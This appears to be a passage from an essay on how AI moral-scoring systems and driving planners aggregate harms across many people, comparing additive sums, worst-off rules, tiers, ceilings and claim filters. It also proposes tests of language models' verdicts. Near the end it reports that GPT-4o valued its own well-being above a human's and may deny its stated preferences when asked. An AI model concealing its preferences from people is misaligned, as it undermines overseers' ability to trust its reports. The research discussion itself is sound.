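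Sorensen and his colleagues tested the formula on four collections of moral judgements. It was right 77.9 per cent of the time on one and 75.4 per cent on another, where always giving the most common answer would have scored about 50 per cent. On the other two it scored 64.4 and 48.2 per cent, less than two points better than always giving the most common answer. Delphi, which its developers had trained on judgements of this kind, did better on all four. These results suggest that counting pros and cons predicts many everyday judgements reasonably well. The researchers did not report cases involving large numbers of people separately, so the results do not show how the formula handles them.

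### One entry for each person

Suppose a program must judge whether to turn off the transmitter now, and gives each affected person an entry. Jones's entry counts for turning it off, and each viewer's counts against. If Jones's relevance is 1 and his support is certain, his entry contributes 1, the most any entry can. The table shows how many viewers it takes to outweigh Jones, depending on how much each viewer's entry contributes.

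| Contribution of each viewer | Viewers needed to outweigh Jones |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2,001 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.98 | 2 |

Adding up scores this way is full aggregation, whatever positive score each viewer gets. Act utilitarianism is the view that we should always do what produces the most total welfare, and *Bounded Morality* (2026) describes its defining commitment as adding up welfare across a broad range of affected individuals. A program with an entry for each person does the same kind of addition, but its scores may have little to do with welfare.

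Because scores are capped at 1, few viewers are needed to outweigh Jones. A program could preserve the stipulated ratio between his claim and a viewer's by giving each viewer 0.0005. But a relevance score estimates whether something bears on the decision, and missing part of the match plainly does, so a viewer's score is likely to be much higher. Convenience scored 0.98 in the biking example, and at that level two viewers outweigh Jones. Two would still be enough if he were dying, because his claim would still contribute at most 1. If strengths were uncapped, it would take more viewers to outweigh his death.

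A relevance cut-off does not help Jones much. If the program drops entries that score below 0.5, each remaining viewer contributes at least 0.5, assuming that their opposition is certain, so three of them outweigh Jones. With a cut-off of 0.9, two are enough. Jones is safe only if the cut-off removes all the viewers.

Value Kaleidoscope could not list an audience in this way, because it starts with 100 candidates and removes near-duplicates. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024) comes closer to counting people. It describes a system that decides whether a request to a chatbot is harmful by summing scores over stakeholders, the actions that might affect them and the effects of those actions. Each effect's score is the product of weights for the type of action and for the effect's likelihood, extent and immediacy.

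The developers fitted these weights to 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts, keeping each weight between 0 and 1. If a minor effect had a hundredth of the score of a major one, 101 stakeholders suffering the minor effect would outweigh one suffering the major effect. The fitted weights for unlikely effects were close to zero, so it would take a large number of stakeholders facing an unlikely effect to outweigh one facing a likely effect. If a weight were exactly zero, unlikely effects would never count, even against one another. These comparisons assume that each person is a separate stakeholder. If "viewers" were a single stakeholder, the size of the audience would not affect the score.

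Other researchers have treated adding up harms as a separate problem from defining harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers a definition meant to be useful in regulating autonomous systems. It also argues that when many people each face some probability of harm, simply adding up the harms weighted by their probabilities is not always appropriate. Its companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), notes that decision theorists have extensively studied how to combine different people's utilities, and that the same issue arises for harms.

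### One entry for each kind of consideration

Now suppose the program lists kinds of consideration, as Value Kaleidoscope does. These scores are invented.

| Consideration | Verdict it favours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's relief from pain | Free him now | 1.0 |
| Viewers' enjoyment | Wait | 0.5 |
| The station's duty to its advertisers | Wait | 0.4 |
| The station's reputation | Wait | 0.3 |

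If the program lists only the first two considerations, it frees Jones by 1.0 to 0.5. If it lists all four, Jones waits, by 1.2 to 1.0. Each result is the same whether ten people are watching or a billion, but the program lets several minor considerations outweigh a grave one. This does not match any of the three positions. A full aggregationist would ask about the size of the audience, and supporters of the other two would free Jones whatever the station had promised its advertisers, unless breaking that promise would seriously harm someone.

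The verdict also depends on how finely the program divides the considerations. Splitting "viewers' enjoyment" into enjoyment, national pride and a shared experience would give the audience three entries instead of one. Value Kaleidoscope produced an average of 5.0 entries per situation with one group of settings and 11.1 with another, so the formula could give different verdicts on the same situation.

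The size of the audience could matter if the relevance score rose with it. Kaleido's scores change with wording. For example, health is not usually relevant when Leticia kisses Marco, but it becomes relevant and counts against the kiss if Marco is sick. The model might similarly score "a billion viewers' enjoyment" higher than "ten viewers' enjoyment". But the score cannot exceed 1, so an audience that starts at 0.5 can at most double its contribution. Dagher also puts a ceiling on small harms, but his is lower for milder harms, while here every kind of harm has the same one. Even a million deaths listed under "the right to life" could not score more than 1. A program that listed only the right to life on each side might score one death and fifty deaths alike, which is close to Taurek's view that the numbers should not count.

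The number of people affected can also influence the sum through an entry for utilitarianism. In the training data, "human life" often appears together with "utilitarianism". The researchers suggest that this is because some of the situations resemble trolley problems, such as sacrificing eighty men to save former President Clinton. An entry for utilitarianism counts in favor of the larger group, but it is only one consideration on the list, worth at most 1.

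GPT-4 had labelled each duty as either perfect, meaning owed to a particular person, or imperfect, meaning owed to nobody in particular. A perfect duty resembles a claim, since the person it is owed to can demand that others fulfil it. The labels might have brought the lists closer to individual claims, but the researchers did not use them in the final dataset.

### Why no fixed score gives limited aggregation

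No set of fixed scores can give limited aggregationists every verdict they want. They want the program to free Jones, to let paralyses add up, to cure two people's headaches rather than one person's, and to save one life rather than cure any number of headaches. Suppose that each kind of claim has a score that stays the same whatever else is at stake, and that the program favours the side with the larger total. Let h be the score for a headache and d the score for a death. The program cures two headaches rather than one only if h is positive, but then enough headaches will total more than d.

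1. To prefer curing two headaches to curing one, the program needs 2h to be greater than h, so h must be greater than zero.
2. To save the life whatever the number of headaches, it needs d to be greater than n × h for every number n.
3. But if h is greater than zero, then n × h is greater than d whenever n is greater than d ÷ h.

The two requirements cannot both hold. If h is zero, the program saves the life but scores curing two headaches the same as curing one. If death had an infinite score, the program would also save the life, but it would score two deaths the same as one, so it would not rank saving two people above saving one.

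If a death scores 1 and a headache scores one ten-billionth, the program would save the life in every headache case that could actually arise, because a headache for all of the roughly eight billion people on Earth would total only about 0.8. But the three boats described earlier, with one death, three lost arms and a hundred broken legs, cause trouble with much smaller numbers. Fixed scores give each boat a single total, so they cannot produce the limited aggregationist's circle of verdicts.

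Giving extra weight to severe harms does not solve the problem. One way to add this weight is to square or cube the strength of each claim before summing, so that stronger claims count for disproportionately more. The table applies this method to the strengths stipulated earlier.

| How the program scores each claim | Viewers to outweigh Jones | Headaches to outweigh a death | Paralyses to outweigh a death |
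|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 2,001 | 1,001 | 2 |
| Strength squared | 4,000,001 | 1,000,001 | 3 |
| Strength cubed | 8,000,000,001 | 1,000,000,001 | 5 |

With cubed scores, almost no real audience is large enough to outweigh the harm to Jones, and the number of paralyses needed rises only from two to five. That might satisfy someone who cares only about which verdicts the program gives in practice. But some finite number of lesser harms can still outweigh a graver one, so the program still sides with the full aggregationist in the philosophical dispute. In the case of the three boats, it also gives at least one verdict that the limited aggregationist rejects, whatever the weights, because the argument there did not depend on particular scores.

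### Two kinds of filter

Value Kaleidoscope and limited aggregation both discard considerations that are not relevant enough, but relevance means something different in each. Value Kaleidoscope compares an entry's relevance score with a fixed cut-off, which the researchers chose to maximize the overlap between the system's lists and GPT-4's. A limited aggregationist compares a claim with the strongest competing claim, as Voorhoeve does in Aggregate Relevant Claims. The table shows the difference for a cut-off of 0.5.

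| Choice | Headache scores 0.6 | Headache scores 0.4 | Limited aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's headache or two other people's | Headaches count | Headaches do not count | Headaches count |
| One death or a billion headaches | Headaches count | Headaches do not count | Headaches do not count |

The proof above assumes that a headache has the same score in both choices. In Value Kaleidoscope it need not, since R(v|a) is the relevance of a consideration to a particular action. In principle the model could give relief from headaches a high score when only headaches are at stake and a low one when someone is dying, and the proof would not apply to such scores. W. D. Ross's theory of duties is similar. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) summarises it as seven basic duties, including keeping promises and not harming others, whose relative weight varies with the circumstances.

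Kaleido's training probably didn't teach it to lower a score in this way. The researchers asked GPT-4 to list "any and all potentially relevant values", including ones that oppose each other, so a minor consideration belongs on the list even when a life is at stake. For example, the list for the case of the wife who needs a hospital includes respect for the law. Kaleido's examples of values that don't belong on a list were ones GPT-4 had generated for other situations. They teach it to recognise values unrelated to the action, not ones that something graver should silence.

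Sorensen's team checked whether Kaleido invents reasons for terrible actions. They wrote ten descriptions of bad actions, including genocide and killing someone without cause, and Kaleido produced nothing in favour of any of them. That is reassuring, but most of the descriptions mention no competing benefit, so they do not show how Kaleido would weigh a billion headaches against one grave harm. One could test this by asking it to score headache relief when someone else has a headache and again when someone else is dying.

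### A sum that is only a summary

A defender of additive scoring can say that this objection treats a convenient summary as a moral theory. A school can average exam marks without holding that good physics makes up for bad French, and a system may likewise add up pros and cons without holding that the pros make up for the cons. Sorensen and his colleagues use additive scoring to show readers how much each value contributes to the result, and to let users exclude a value by setting its weight to zero. They also found that a situation is more likely to be ambiguous or controversial when the scores are more evenly divided between the possible answers. The total can be useful in these ways even if it gives the wrong answer about whom to save.

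Sorensen's doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), describes Value Kaleidoscope as a model for assessing which values are relevant and for "giving contextual judgments based on a value description". A judgement based on one value need not involve adding it to others. His follow-up method, which does not depend on adding up scores, infers what he calls a value profile, a description of the values that could have led a particular person to their judgements. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) does not depend on the sum either when it uses the Value Kaleidoscope data to test whether small language models can tell what supports an action from what opposes it.

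The comparison with exam marks works only if nobody acts on the total alone. If a school admits pupils by their average mark, a good mark in physics makes up for a bad one in French. Similarly, a hospital that treats whichever group has the higher score has adopted a rule about aggregation, even if the software's developers describe the score as a summary.

The sum is also hard to reconcile with the value pluralism that motivated the project. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) describes a view, associated with Isaiah Berlin, that values can conflict and that no common metric exists for comparing them. Adding relevance scores treats all values as if they were on one scale. Sorensen and his colleagues say that they take no hard stance on such questions, and their lists keep the values separate, so a pluralist can use the lists and ignore the total. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral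 reasoning in language models, does not require a total. It checks whether a response gives weights or priority rules to the considerations and explains how they interact. Some criteria let a model end by explaining the trade-offs between several valid options instead of choosing one.

Users who can change the weights could produce the limited aggregationist's verdicts themselves. A station manager could set the weight on the viewers' enjoyment to zero while Jones is trapped, then restore it when scheduling routine maintenance. The sum would then give the right answer in both cases, but only because the manager had already decided when that enjoyment counts.

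## What scoring rules would protect the one person?

A station manager can protect Jones without changing the program's rule by setting the weight on the viewers' enjoyment to zero. A designer could instead replace the program's plain sum with another rule. Most alternatives to a plain sum can give limited aggregationists the three verdicts they want: free Jones, prevent the thousand paralyses, and save a life rather than cure any number of headaches. But each of them also gives strange verdicts in other cases.

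To compare the rules, suppose that everyone has a welfare of 1,000 before any harm, and that a harm lowers it by the strength assigned to it earlier. A dead person is then at 0, a paralysed person at 400, Jones at 800 during his shocks, someone with a mild headache at 999, and a viewer who misses part of the match at 999.9.

### Judging an outcome by its worst-off person

The simplest protective rule ranks outcomes by the welfare of whoever is worst off. *Bounded Morality* uses such a rule to represent contractualism:

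value of an action = min<sub>v</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> U<sub>v</sub>(s(t))

Here U<sub>v</sub> is the welfare of person v, s(t) is the state of the world at time t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later welfare count for less. The action's value is the lowest total that any one person gets. The paper calls its formulas for ethical theories caricatures.

If Jones waits, the lowest welfare is 800, and if the rescuers free him it is 999.9, so the rule favors freeing him however large the audience is. It also favors saving the life over curing headaches, since the lowest welfare is 999 if the life is saved and 0 if it isn't. But it favors saving the life over preventing the paralyses as well, since the lowest welfare is then 400 rather than 0, and this would hold even if a million people faced paralysis.

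The rule may not protect even Jones. Suppose one viewer is in hospital with a painful illness and has a welfare of 500, which would drop to 499.9 if the station interrupted the match. She is worse off than Jones whatever the rescuers do, so under the rule he has to wait to spare her that small loss. Among millions of viewers, there will almost certainly be someone like her.

Scanlon would not let a worse-off person's complaint about a small loss defeat Jones's, because he compares what people stand to lose, not only how badly off they are. Suppose an agent can either raise Ann's welfare from 100 to 101 or stop Ben's from falling from 900 to 200. Helping Ann gives the higher minimum, but Ben's objection is far stronger, even if Ann's condition gives her claim some extra weight.

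A designer can get closer to Scanlon by scoring losses. *Quantifying Harm* defines the harm to a person as the amount by which her welfare falls below a default level or the level she would have had under the alternative, whichever is lower. With a default of 1,000, waiting harms Jones by 200 and freeing him harms each viewer by 0.1, including the one in hospital. A program that minimized the largest harm to any one person would free him. But it would also save one person from death rather than any number from paralysis, and it would rank one death and two deaths equally.

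Leximin breaks some of these ties. It compares the worst-off people in two outcomes, then the second worst-off if those are equal, and so on. If the choice is between one person dying and two people dying, the worst-off person is at 0 either way, but the second worst-off is at 0 only if two die, so leximin favors saving the two. Under leximin, the number of people matters only among those who are equally badly off.

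A designer can end up with leximin by accepting a much weaker principle. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, assumes that for any gain to a worse-off person, there is some smaller loss that any number of better-off people should bear, provided they stay better off than she is. Suppose that loss is one unit. Now copy the whole population 500 times. Helping the 500 people in her position one after another takes 500 units from each of the better-off people. If copying a population should not change the verdict, then in the original population it is also right for each better-off person to lose 500 units so that she can gain. Leximin is the only rule that satisfies both principles along with transitivity and two standard conditions.

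### Mixing the average with the worst case

Engineers who design self-driving cars have tried giving weight to both the overall risk and the worst-off person. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote a planner that generates many possible paths for a car, estimates the risk to every road user on each path, and scores the paths with this formula, in which lower is better:

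J<sub>Risk</sub> = w<sub>B</sub>J<sub>B</sub> + w<sub>E</sub>J<sub>E</sub> + w<sub>M</sub>J<sub>M</sub> − w<sub>B</sub>J<sub>R</sub>

A road user's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. J<sub>B</sub> is the average risk, J<sub>E</sub> is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, and J<sub>M</sub> is the greatest harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. J<sub>R</sub> reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for the danger. The w's are weights.

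The table applies the formula to the three standing cases, with equal weights, a power of 1, no responsibility term, and the stipulated strengths divided by 1,000. It does not use the planner's harm scale, because the researchers deliberately avoid saying whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury.

| Option | Average | Inequality | Greatest harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Jones in pain | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.2000 | 0.2000 |
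| Interrupt a million viewers | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Let one person die | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 1.0000 | 1.0030 |
| Leave 1,000 people paralysed | 0.5994 | 0.0012 | 0.6000 | 1.2006 |
| Let one person die | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Leave a million people with headaches | 0.0010 | 0.0000 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |

The formula always gives the limited aggregationist's verdict because the researchers made each term independent of the number of road users. The average harm never exceeds 0.001, however many people have a headache.

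The weights therefore set a cut-off. When a large crowd faces a small harm h and one person faces a grave harm G, the crowd's average is close to h and the inequality terms are close to zero. Enough small harms outweigh the grave one only if h ÷ G is greater than w<sub>M</sub> ÷ (w<sub>B</sub> + w<sub>M</sub>). Equal weights put the cut-off at a half. If w<sub>M</sub> is zero there is no cut-off, as in full aggregation, and if w<sub>B</sub> is zero no number of lesser harms can outweigh a greater one.

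The inequality term can lead the planner to endanger someone for nobody's benefit. Suppose a passenger faces a risk of 0.1 whatever the car does, and a pedestrian faces either no risk or a risk of 0.1, depending on the path. Suppose also that the greatest possible harm is the same on both paths. The safer path gets a penalty of 0.05 for average risk and 0.1 for inequality, while the more dangerous path gets 0.1 for average risk and none for inequality. With equal weights, the planner would choose the more dangerous path because its penalties add up to 0.1 rather than 0.15.

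Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner with equal weights and no responsibility term in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Compared with a planner that protected only its own car, it lowered the highest risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, and left the car's own highest risks about the same. However, the total harm to others in the simulated accidents was similar under both planners, and the simulated road users did not react to the car. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), a planner that minimised everyone's risk together did best. One that minimised only other people's risk put its own car in significant danger without consistently making the others much safer. Neither study tested small harms to many people against a grave harm to one.

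A mixture can also change with circumstances. Hospitals normally give some priority to the sickest patients, but guidelines for disasters tell them to treat those most likely to survive. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, capture this shift with a formula in which v is the welfare of the whole population:

v = (1 − ρ(v)) × average welfare + ρ(v) × welfare of the worst-off person

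Welfare runs from 0 to 1, and the weight ρ rises with v, so the rule becomes more utilitarian as things get worse. The reverse, in which the worst-off matter more when things are bad, has also been described.

The circularity is deliberate, because a simple switch between two rules can contradict itself. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator, which would raise one patient's chance of survival from 10 to 20 per cent or another's from 50 to 100 per cent. The hospital maximizes average welfare when welfare is below 0.4, and the welfare of the worst-off patient otherwise. If it maximizes the average, it treats the stronger patient and average welfare is 0.55, which is too high for that rule to apply. If it maximizes the welfare of the worst-off, it treats the weaker patient, whose welfare is then 0.2, which is too low for that rule to apply.

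When ρ(v) is v, the formula becomes v = average ÷ (1 + average − minimum), which favours the stronger patient by 0.38 to 0.30. Under this rule, a hospital with ventilators for half its patients should treat the weaker ones first only when they are fewer than about 19 per cent of the total. With ventilators for nine in ten, the threshold is about 79 per cent. The rule also yields the three verdicts that limited aggregationists accept. For example, it favours preventing the thousand paralyses by 0.50 to 0.40.

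Counting people the choice does not affect can change the result under both mixtures. If 9,000 unaffected people join the thousand who face paralysis and the one who faces death, the paralyses barely change the averages, and saving the one life now scores higher than preventing the paralyses under both formulas. If another patient is dying and cannot be saved, the worst-off person is at 0 whatever the doctor does. The triage formula then depends only on the average, and 1,001 headaches outweigh a death. Under the planner's formula, it takes about 3,000.

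Sakamoto proves a result that helps explain the trouble with bystanders. It concerns three conditions that look reasonable. The first is that an outcome that is better for everyone is better. The second is that a large gain to the poorest person outweighs small losses to any number of well-off people. The third is that there is some fixed number of people whose large gains outweigh one person's small loss, whatever the size of the population. No transitive ranking can meet all three, because alternating trades of the last two kinds can leave everyone worse off than at the start, even though each trade counts as an improvement. A transitive rule that keeps the first two conditions therefore cannot let a fixed number of people suffice. It can instead require a fixed share of the population, but then adding bystanders raises the number of people needed.

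*Quantifying Harm* instead adds up everyone's harms, then adds a penalty if an option harms some identifiable group much more than the average person. The groups could be all sets of up to five people. With a very large penalty, the rule frees Jones and saves a life rather than curing headaches. If the choice is between saving one life and preventing 1,000 paralyses, though, the 1,000 are nearly everyone involved, so none of them is much worse off than average and the rule saves the one life. Bystanders have the opposite effect under this rule. Adding 9,000 of them lowers the average, so both options incur the penalty. The choice then depends on the plain sum, and the rule prevents the paralyses.

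### Tiers and ceilings

A tiered rule compares options by their total upper-tier harm and uses lower-tier harm only to break ties. If the upper tier contains harms with a strength of 100 or more, the rule gives all three of the limited aggregationist's verdicts, because paralysis, death and Jones's shocks are in that tier and headaches and missed football are in the lower one.

If harms are ranked in strength from 1,000 down to 1 in steps of one, a designer who puts death and headaches in different tiers has to draw a boundary between two neighbouring strengths, say between 100 and 99. One person with a harm of 100 then has priority over eight billion people with a harm of 99, even though eleven harms of 100 outweigh a death. Adding tiers creates more such boundaries. Liao and Lim accept a boundary like this, but it is a particular problem for software that estimates severity, because an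 error of one unit can decide whether the harms to eight billion people count against the one.

Tiers also work badly with risks, since two paths for a car hardly ever carry the same risk of death. If any difference in that risk came before speed or comfort, the car would barely move. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, mention a planner that ranks road users by priority and reduces their collision risks in that order. Their own system uses the average, equality and greatest-harm terms from the Geisslinger planner to score risk during training, and learns to drive quickly and smoothly while keeping the accumulated score below a limit. Geisslinger and colleagues similarly set a maximum acceptable risk. Below it, the planner adds risk, discomfort and delay into one score, so a small gain in comfort can outweigh a small increase in danger. If every path exceeds the maximum,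 the planner considers only risk.

Sakamoto proposes a softer tier, which adds up how far people fall below a threshold and counts everything else only through the population's average. With a threshold of 900 and equal weights on the two parts, this rule favors freeing Jones. Two paralyses outweigh a death, but no number of healthy people's headaches does, and adding healthy bystanders does not change these results. However, a chronically ill person at 800 is already below the threshold, so her headache counts in full, and 901 headaches among people like her outweigh a death.

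The other way to limit small harms is a ceiling on their total, as in Dagher's bounded aggregation. One formula for n people with the same harm is

total = C × (1 − (1 − s ÷ C)<sup>n</sup>)

where s is the strength of one harm and C is the ceiling. If the ceiling is 500 for headaches, 100 for missed football and 100,000 for paralyses, the rule again gives all three verdicts.

A drawback of this rule is that the last people added count for almost nothing. Ten thousand headaches bring the total to within about a millionth of its limit of 500, so the next ten thousand together add about a millionth. Suppose a doctor can cure 20,000 people's headaches in one town or 10,000 people's in another, where one resident would also get back fifteen minutes of football. The football is worth 0.1, so under this rule the doctor should go to the second town.

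Weights that shrink with a person's rank have a similar effect. Sakamoto examines a rule that gives the worst-off person a weight of 1 and divides the weight by 1.01 with each step up the ranking, so the weights never total more than 101. In a population of a million, this rule can rank leaving everyone at 100 above an outcome in which one person drops to 90, 999 stay at 100 and the other 999,000 rise to 300.

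### Filtering claims before adding them

Limited aggregation compares a claim with the particular claims against it, and none of these rules does that. A program could make that comparison for a choice between two groups as follows.

1. List every person who stands to lose something, the option that would spare them, and the strength of their claim.
2. For each side, find the strongest claim on the other side.
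3. Discard any claim less than a fifth as strong as that.
4. Add up the remaining claims on each side and choose the larger total.

The program gives the same verdicts as Voorhoeve's principle on the standing cases. It frees Jones by 200 to 0, for example, and prevents the thousand paralyses by 600,000 to 1,000. Bystanders make no difference because they have no claims, and another patient whom nobody can save makes no difference either.

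These verdicts depend on the input, as three ways of describing a million viewers show.

| Input | Jones's side after filtering | Viewers' side after filtering | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones at 200, each viewer at 0.1 | 200 | 0 | Free Jones |
| Jones at 200, one entry for "viewers' enjoyment" at 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | Wait |
| Relevance scores of 1 for Jones and 0.98 for each viewer | 1 | 980,000 | Wait |

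In the middle row, the single entry for the audience is so large that the program discards Jones's claim. In the last row, the scores do not measure what anyone stands to lose, so nothing looks small enough to discard. The filter therefore needs each claim to belong to a particular person and the strengths of all claims to be measured on a common scale. The lists and scores behind Value Kaleidoscope's sum meet neither requirement.

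The program must also combine everything one person stands to lose into a single claim. If it listed a dying woman's claim as ten considerations of 100 each, her strongest claim would be 100. Claims of 20 or more would then count against her, and 41 people with claims of 25 each would outweigh her life.

Someone has to supply the strengths, and Echenique and colleagues point out that their formula assumes welfare is comparable between people. Supplying them is easier in triage, where doctors can measure benefits in chances of survival or years of life. A language model reading a description of the transmitter room would have to estimate how an hour of shocks compares with fifteen minutes of football. If its estimate for a viewer were 40 instead of 0.1, the filter would let the whole audience through.

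Even with perfect data, the filter has the same problems as limited aggregation. For example, it can rank three options in a circle, and it can give odd verdicts when a group mixes strong and weak claims.

### Choosing a rule without choosing a side

A designer can discard any option that is worse for someone and better for nobody, since all three positions allow that. If every claim in the program's domain is at least a fifth as strong as every other, a plain sum and the comparative filter give the same verdicts. This can happen when patients are waiting for similar operations. The designer can then use the sum without deciding between full and limited aggregation, although a non-aggregationist would still object.

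When the harms vary more widely, choosing a rule commits the designer to a view about which harms can outweigh a death. Worst-off rules forbid sacrificing one life to prevent paralyses, however many, while tiers, ceilings and the filter mean that some harms can never outweigh a death. In a mixed rule, this commitment lies in the weights, and it is easy to miss because they look like technical settings. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to a future social consensus, but whoever sets them also sets the cut-off.

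The designer could instead have the program calculate the sum, the strongest single claim and the filtered sum, act when all three agree, and otherwise refer the case to a person. This program could decide between one death and one headache, but it would refer all three standing cases. Referral also favors one side when time matters. If the program refers Jones's case to a committee, he stays in the transmitter room while the committee meets, which is the outcome a full aggregationist would choose.

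## Do language models' verdicts follow the additive rule?

A language model's answers might match those of a person who adds up harms, even though nobody writes an additive formula into the model. A researcher could test this by asking it to choose between a grave harm to one person and smaller harms to others, varying how many others there are and how badly each would be harmed.

### What a direct test would look like

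Suppose a rescuer can either save one person from death or spare a number of strangers a smaller harm. A researcher could combine four smaller harms with ten crowd sizes, from one person to a billion, each ten times the last, to make forty choices. The table gives the smallest crowd that would take priority over the dying person under each position, assuming the stipulated strengths and a threshold of one fifth.

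| Harm to each stranger | Full aggregation | Limited aggregation | Non-aggregation | Ignoring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysis (600) | 2 | 2 | No number | No number |
| Lost arm (500) | 3 | 3 | No number | No number |
| Broken leg (125) | 9 | No number | No number | No number |
| Mild headache (1) | 1,001 | No number | No number | No number |

A model may weigh these harms differently, so the figures matter less than whether every harm has an outweighing number or only the graver ones do, and how fast that number rises as the harm gets milder. The last two columns are identical because a model that ignores how many people are harmed compares only the kinds of harm, and death is the worst of them.

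A full aggregationist who gives headaches a tiny weight can also look like a limited one, since even a billion headaches may be too few to outweigh a death. Testing harms that differ by smaller steps would help distinguish the two. Suppose that, in a model's verdicts, it takes 4, 5 and 6 cases of three successively milder harms to outweigh a death. If the model is adding, it should take about 7 cases of the next harm down. If it takes more than a billion, even though the two harms are similar, addition is a poor explanation.

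Other choices separate positions that the forty cannot.

| Choice | Full aggregation | Limited aggregation | Non-aggregation | Ignoring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One death or five deaths | Save the five | Save the five | Save the five, if the extra people break the tie | No preference |
| One death, or another death and a sore throat | Cure the sore throat too | No preference, on Kamm's view | Depends on what may break a tie | Unclear |
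| 3 lost arms or 100 broken legs | Broken legs | Broken legs | Lost arms | Lost arms |
| The same two groups, with one dying person also in reach | Broken legs | Lost arms, on Voorhoeve's principle | The dying person | The dying person |

A model that shows no preference between one death and five might be ignoring numbers or might be giving Taurek's answer. Taurek does count objects, so researchers can also ask the model about objects to help distinguish the two.

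A model has to be asked whom the rescuer should help because, like Damschroder's respondents, it might answer differently if asked to compare benefits. The cases should also be unfamiliar, since people have discussed Jones, the trolley and the dust specks so much online that a model may have learned the usual answers. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers increasingly use cases unlike the training data to test whether a model is reasoning or only imitating reasoning, but rarely do so in ethics.

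Presenting the forty choices in both option orders and three wordings, with ten repetitions of each version, would take 2,400 answers from each model. That is not many for this field. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) planned 5,940 calls per model for a questionnaire on utilitarian attitudes.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on a language model. GPT-4 favored balanced compromises in the cases described earlier, but nobody in those cases faced a grave harm. The remaining evidence comes from studies that varied numbers without varying severity in this way, or that examined a related question.

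### Fitting a curve to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) come closest to answering this question in *Utility Engineering*. They showed a model two descriptions of the state of the world, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and ran each prompt ten times. Their main experiments covered 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024.

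The method estimates a utility for each outcome from these answers, treating each utility as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. The chance of choosing one outcome over another then depends on the gap between the two means and the widths of the curves. If the fitted utilities predict the choices well, a single ranking accounts for most of the model's choices.

To compare quantities, they described outcomes such as N lives in a particular country, and found that this curve often fitted the utilities very closely:

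U<sub>X</sub>(N) = a<sub>X</sub> ln N + b<sub>X</sub>

Here X is the kind of good, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants fitted for each good. Doubling N always adds the same utility, whether from one to two or from a million to two million, so each further life adds less than the one before. If two goods have the same slope a, the model's choices between them still follow the additive rule exactly.

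1. The model prefers N units of X to M units of Y when a ln N + b<sub>X</sub> is greater than a ln M + b<sub>Y</sub>.
2. Since a is positive, we can divide both sides by a and then raise e to the power of each side. The condition becomes N × e<sup>b<sub>X</sub>/a</sup> > M × e<sup>b<sub>Y</sub>/a</sup>.
3. If we call e<sup>b/a</sup> the weight of one unit, the model prefers whichever side has the larger number of units multiplied by the weight per unit.

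The last line is full aggregation, with a weight in place of a claim's strength. The logarithm changes both curves in the same way, so it cancels out of the comparison.

If the slopes differ, the rate of exchange between headaches and deaths changes with the scale. In an invented example, a model's utility for preventing M deaths is ln M + ln 1,000. Its utility for preventing N headaches could be ln N, which has the same slope, or ½ ln N, which has half the slope.

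| Deaths on one side | Headaches that match them, same slope | Headaches that match them, half the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10 billion |

If the slope on ln N is the same for headaches as for deaths, a death is always worth a thousand headaches. If the headache slope is half the death slope, each death is worth a million headaches when one person is dying and a hundred million when a hundred are. Because ln N has no upper limit, enough headaches outweigh a death on any positive slope, so neither model follows limited aggregation. Voorhoeve made the same point about people's sense of numbers.

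The logarithm does matter when there is risk. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities for a gamble came closer to the average of the utilities of its possible results. If that held for lives, and utility rose with ln N, a model would value saving ten people for certain the same as an even chance of saving one person or a hundred, which saves 50.5 people on average. A model could therefore add up lives when the results are certain and depart a long way from addition when they are not.

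### What the exchange rates leave open

Mazeika and colleagues used the curves to calculate how many units of one good are worth one unit of another. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also put its own well-being, measured in QALYs, above that of a middle-class American. They add that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked outright.

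These rates compare equal harms to different people, but the dispute about aggregation concerns unequal harms. A model that counts an American death as a tenth of a Japanese death could still be adding up harms, but it would be weighting claims by nationality, which no position in this debate treats as relevant to a claim's strength. If the slopes for the two countries differ, the ten-to-one ratio also holds only at one scale.

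The method also makes a ceiling hard to detect. Mazeika and colleagues removed any good whose curve had a fitting error above 0.05. If a model gave no weight to headaches beyond the first thousand, its curve would rise and then flatten. A logarithm fits that shape poorly, so the researchers might drop the good that showed a limit. If they tested only small numbers, the flattening might not appear, and the fitted curve would keep rising beyond the data.

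The question put to the models was also about which state of the world they would prefer. A model could, like Rüger, prefer the world with fewer headaches and still advise a rescuer to save the dying person. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, so the utilities still fail to predict many of their choices.

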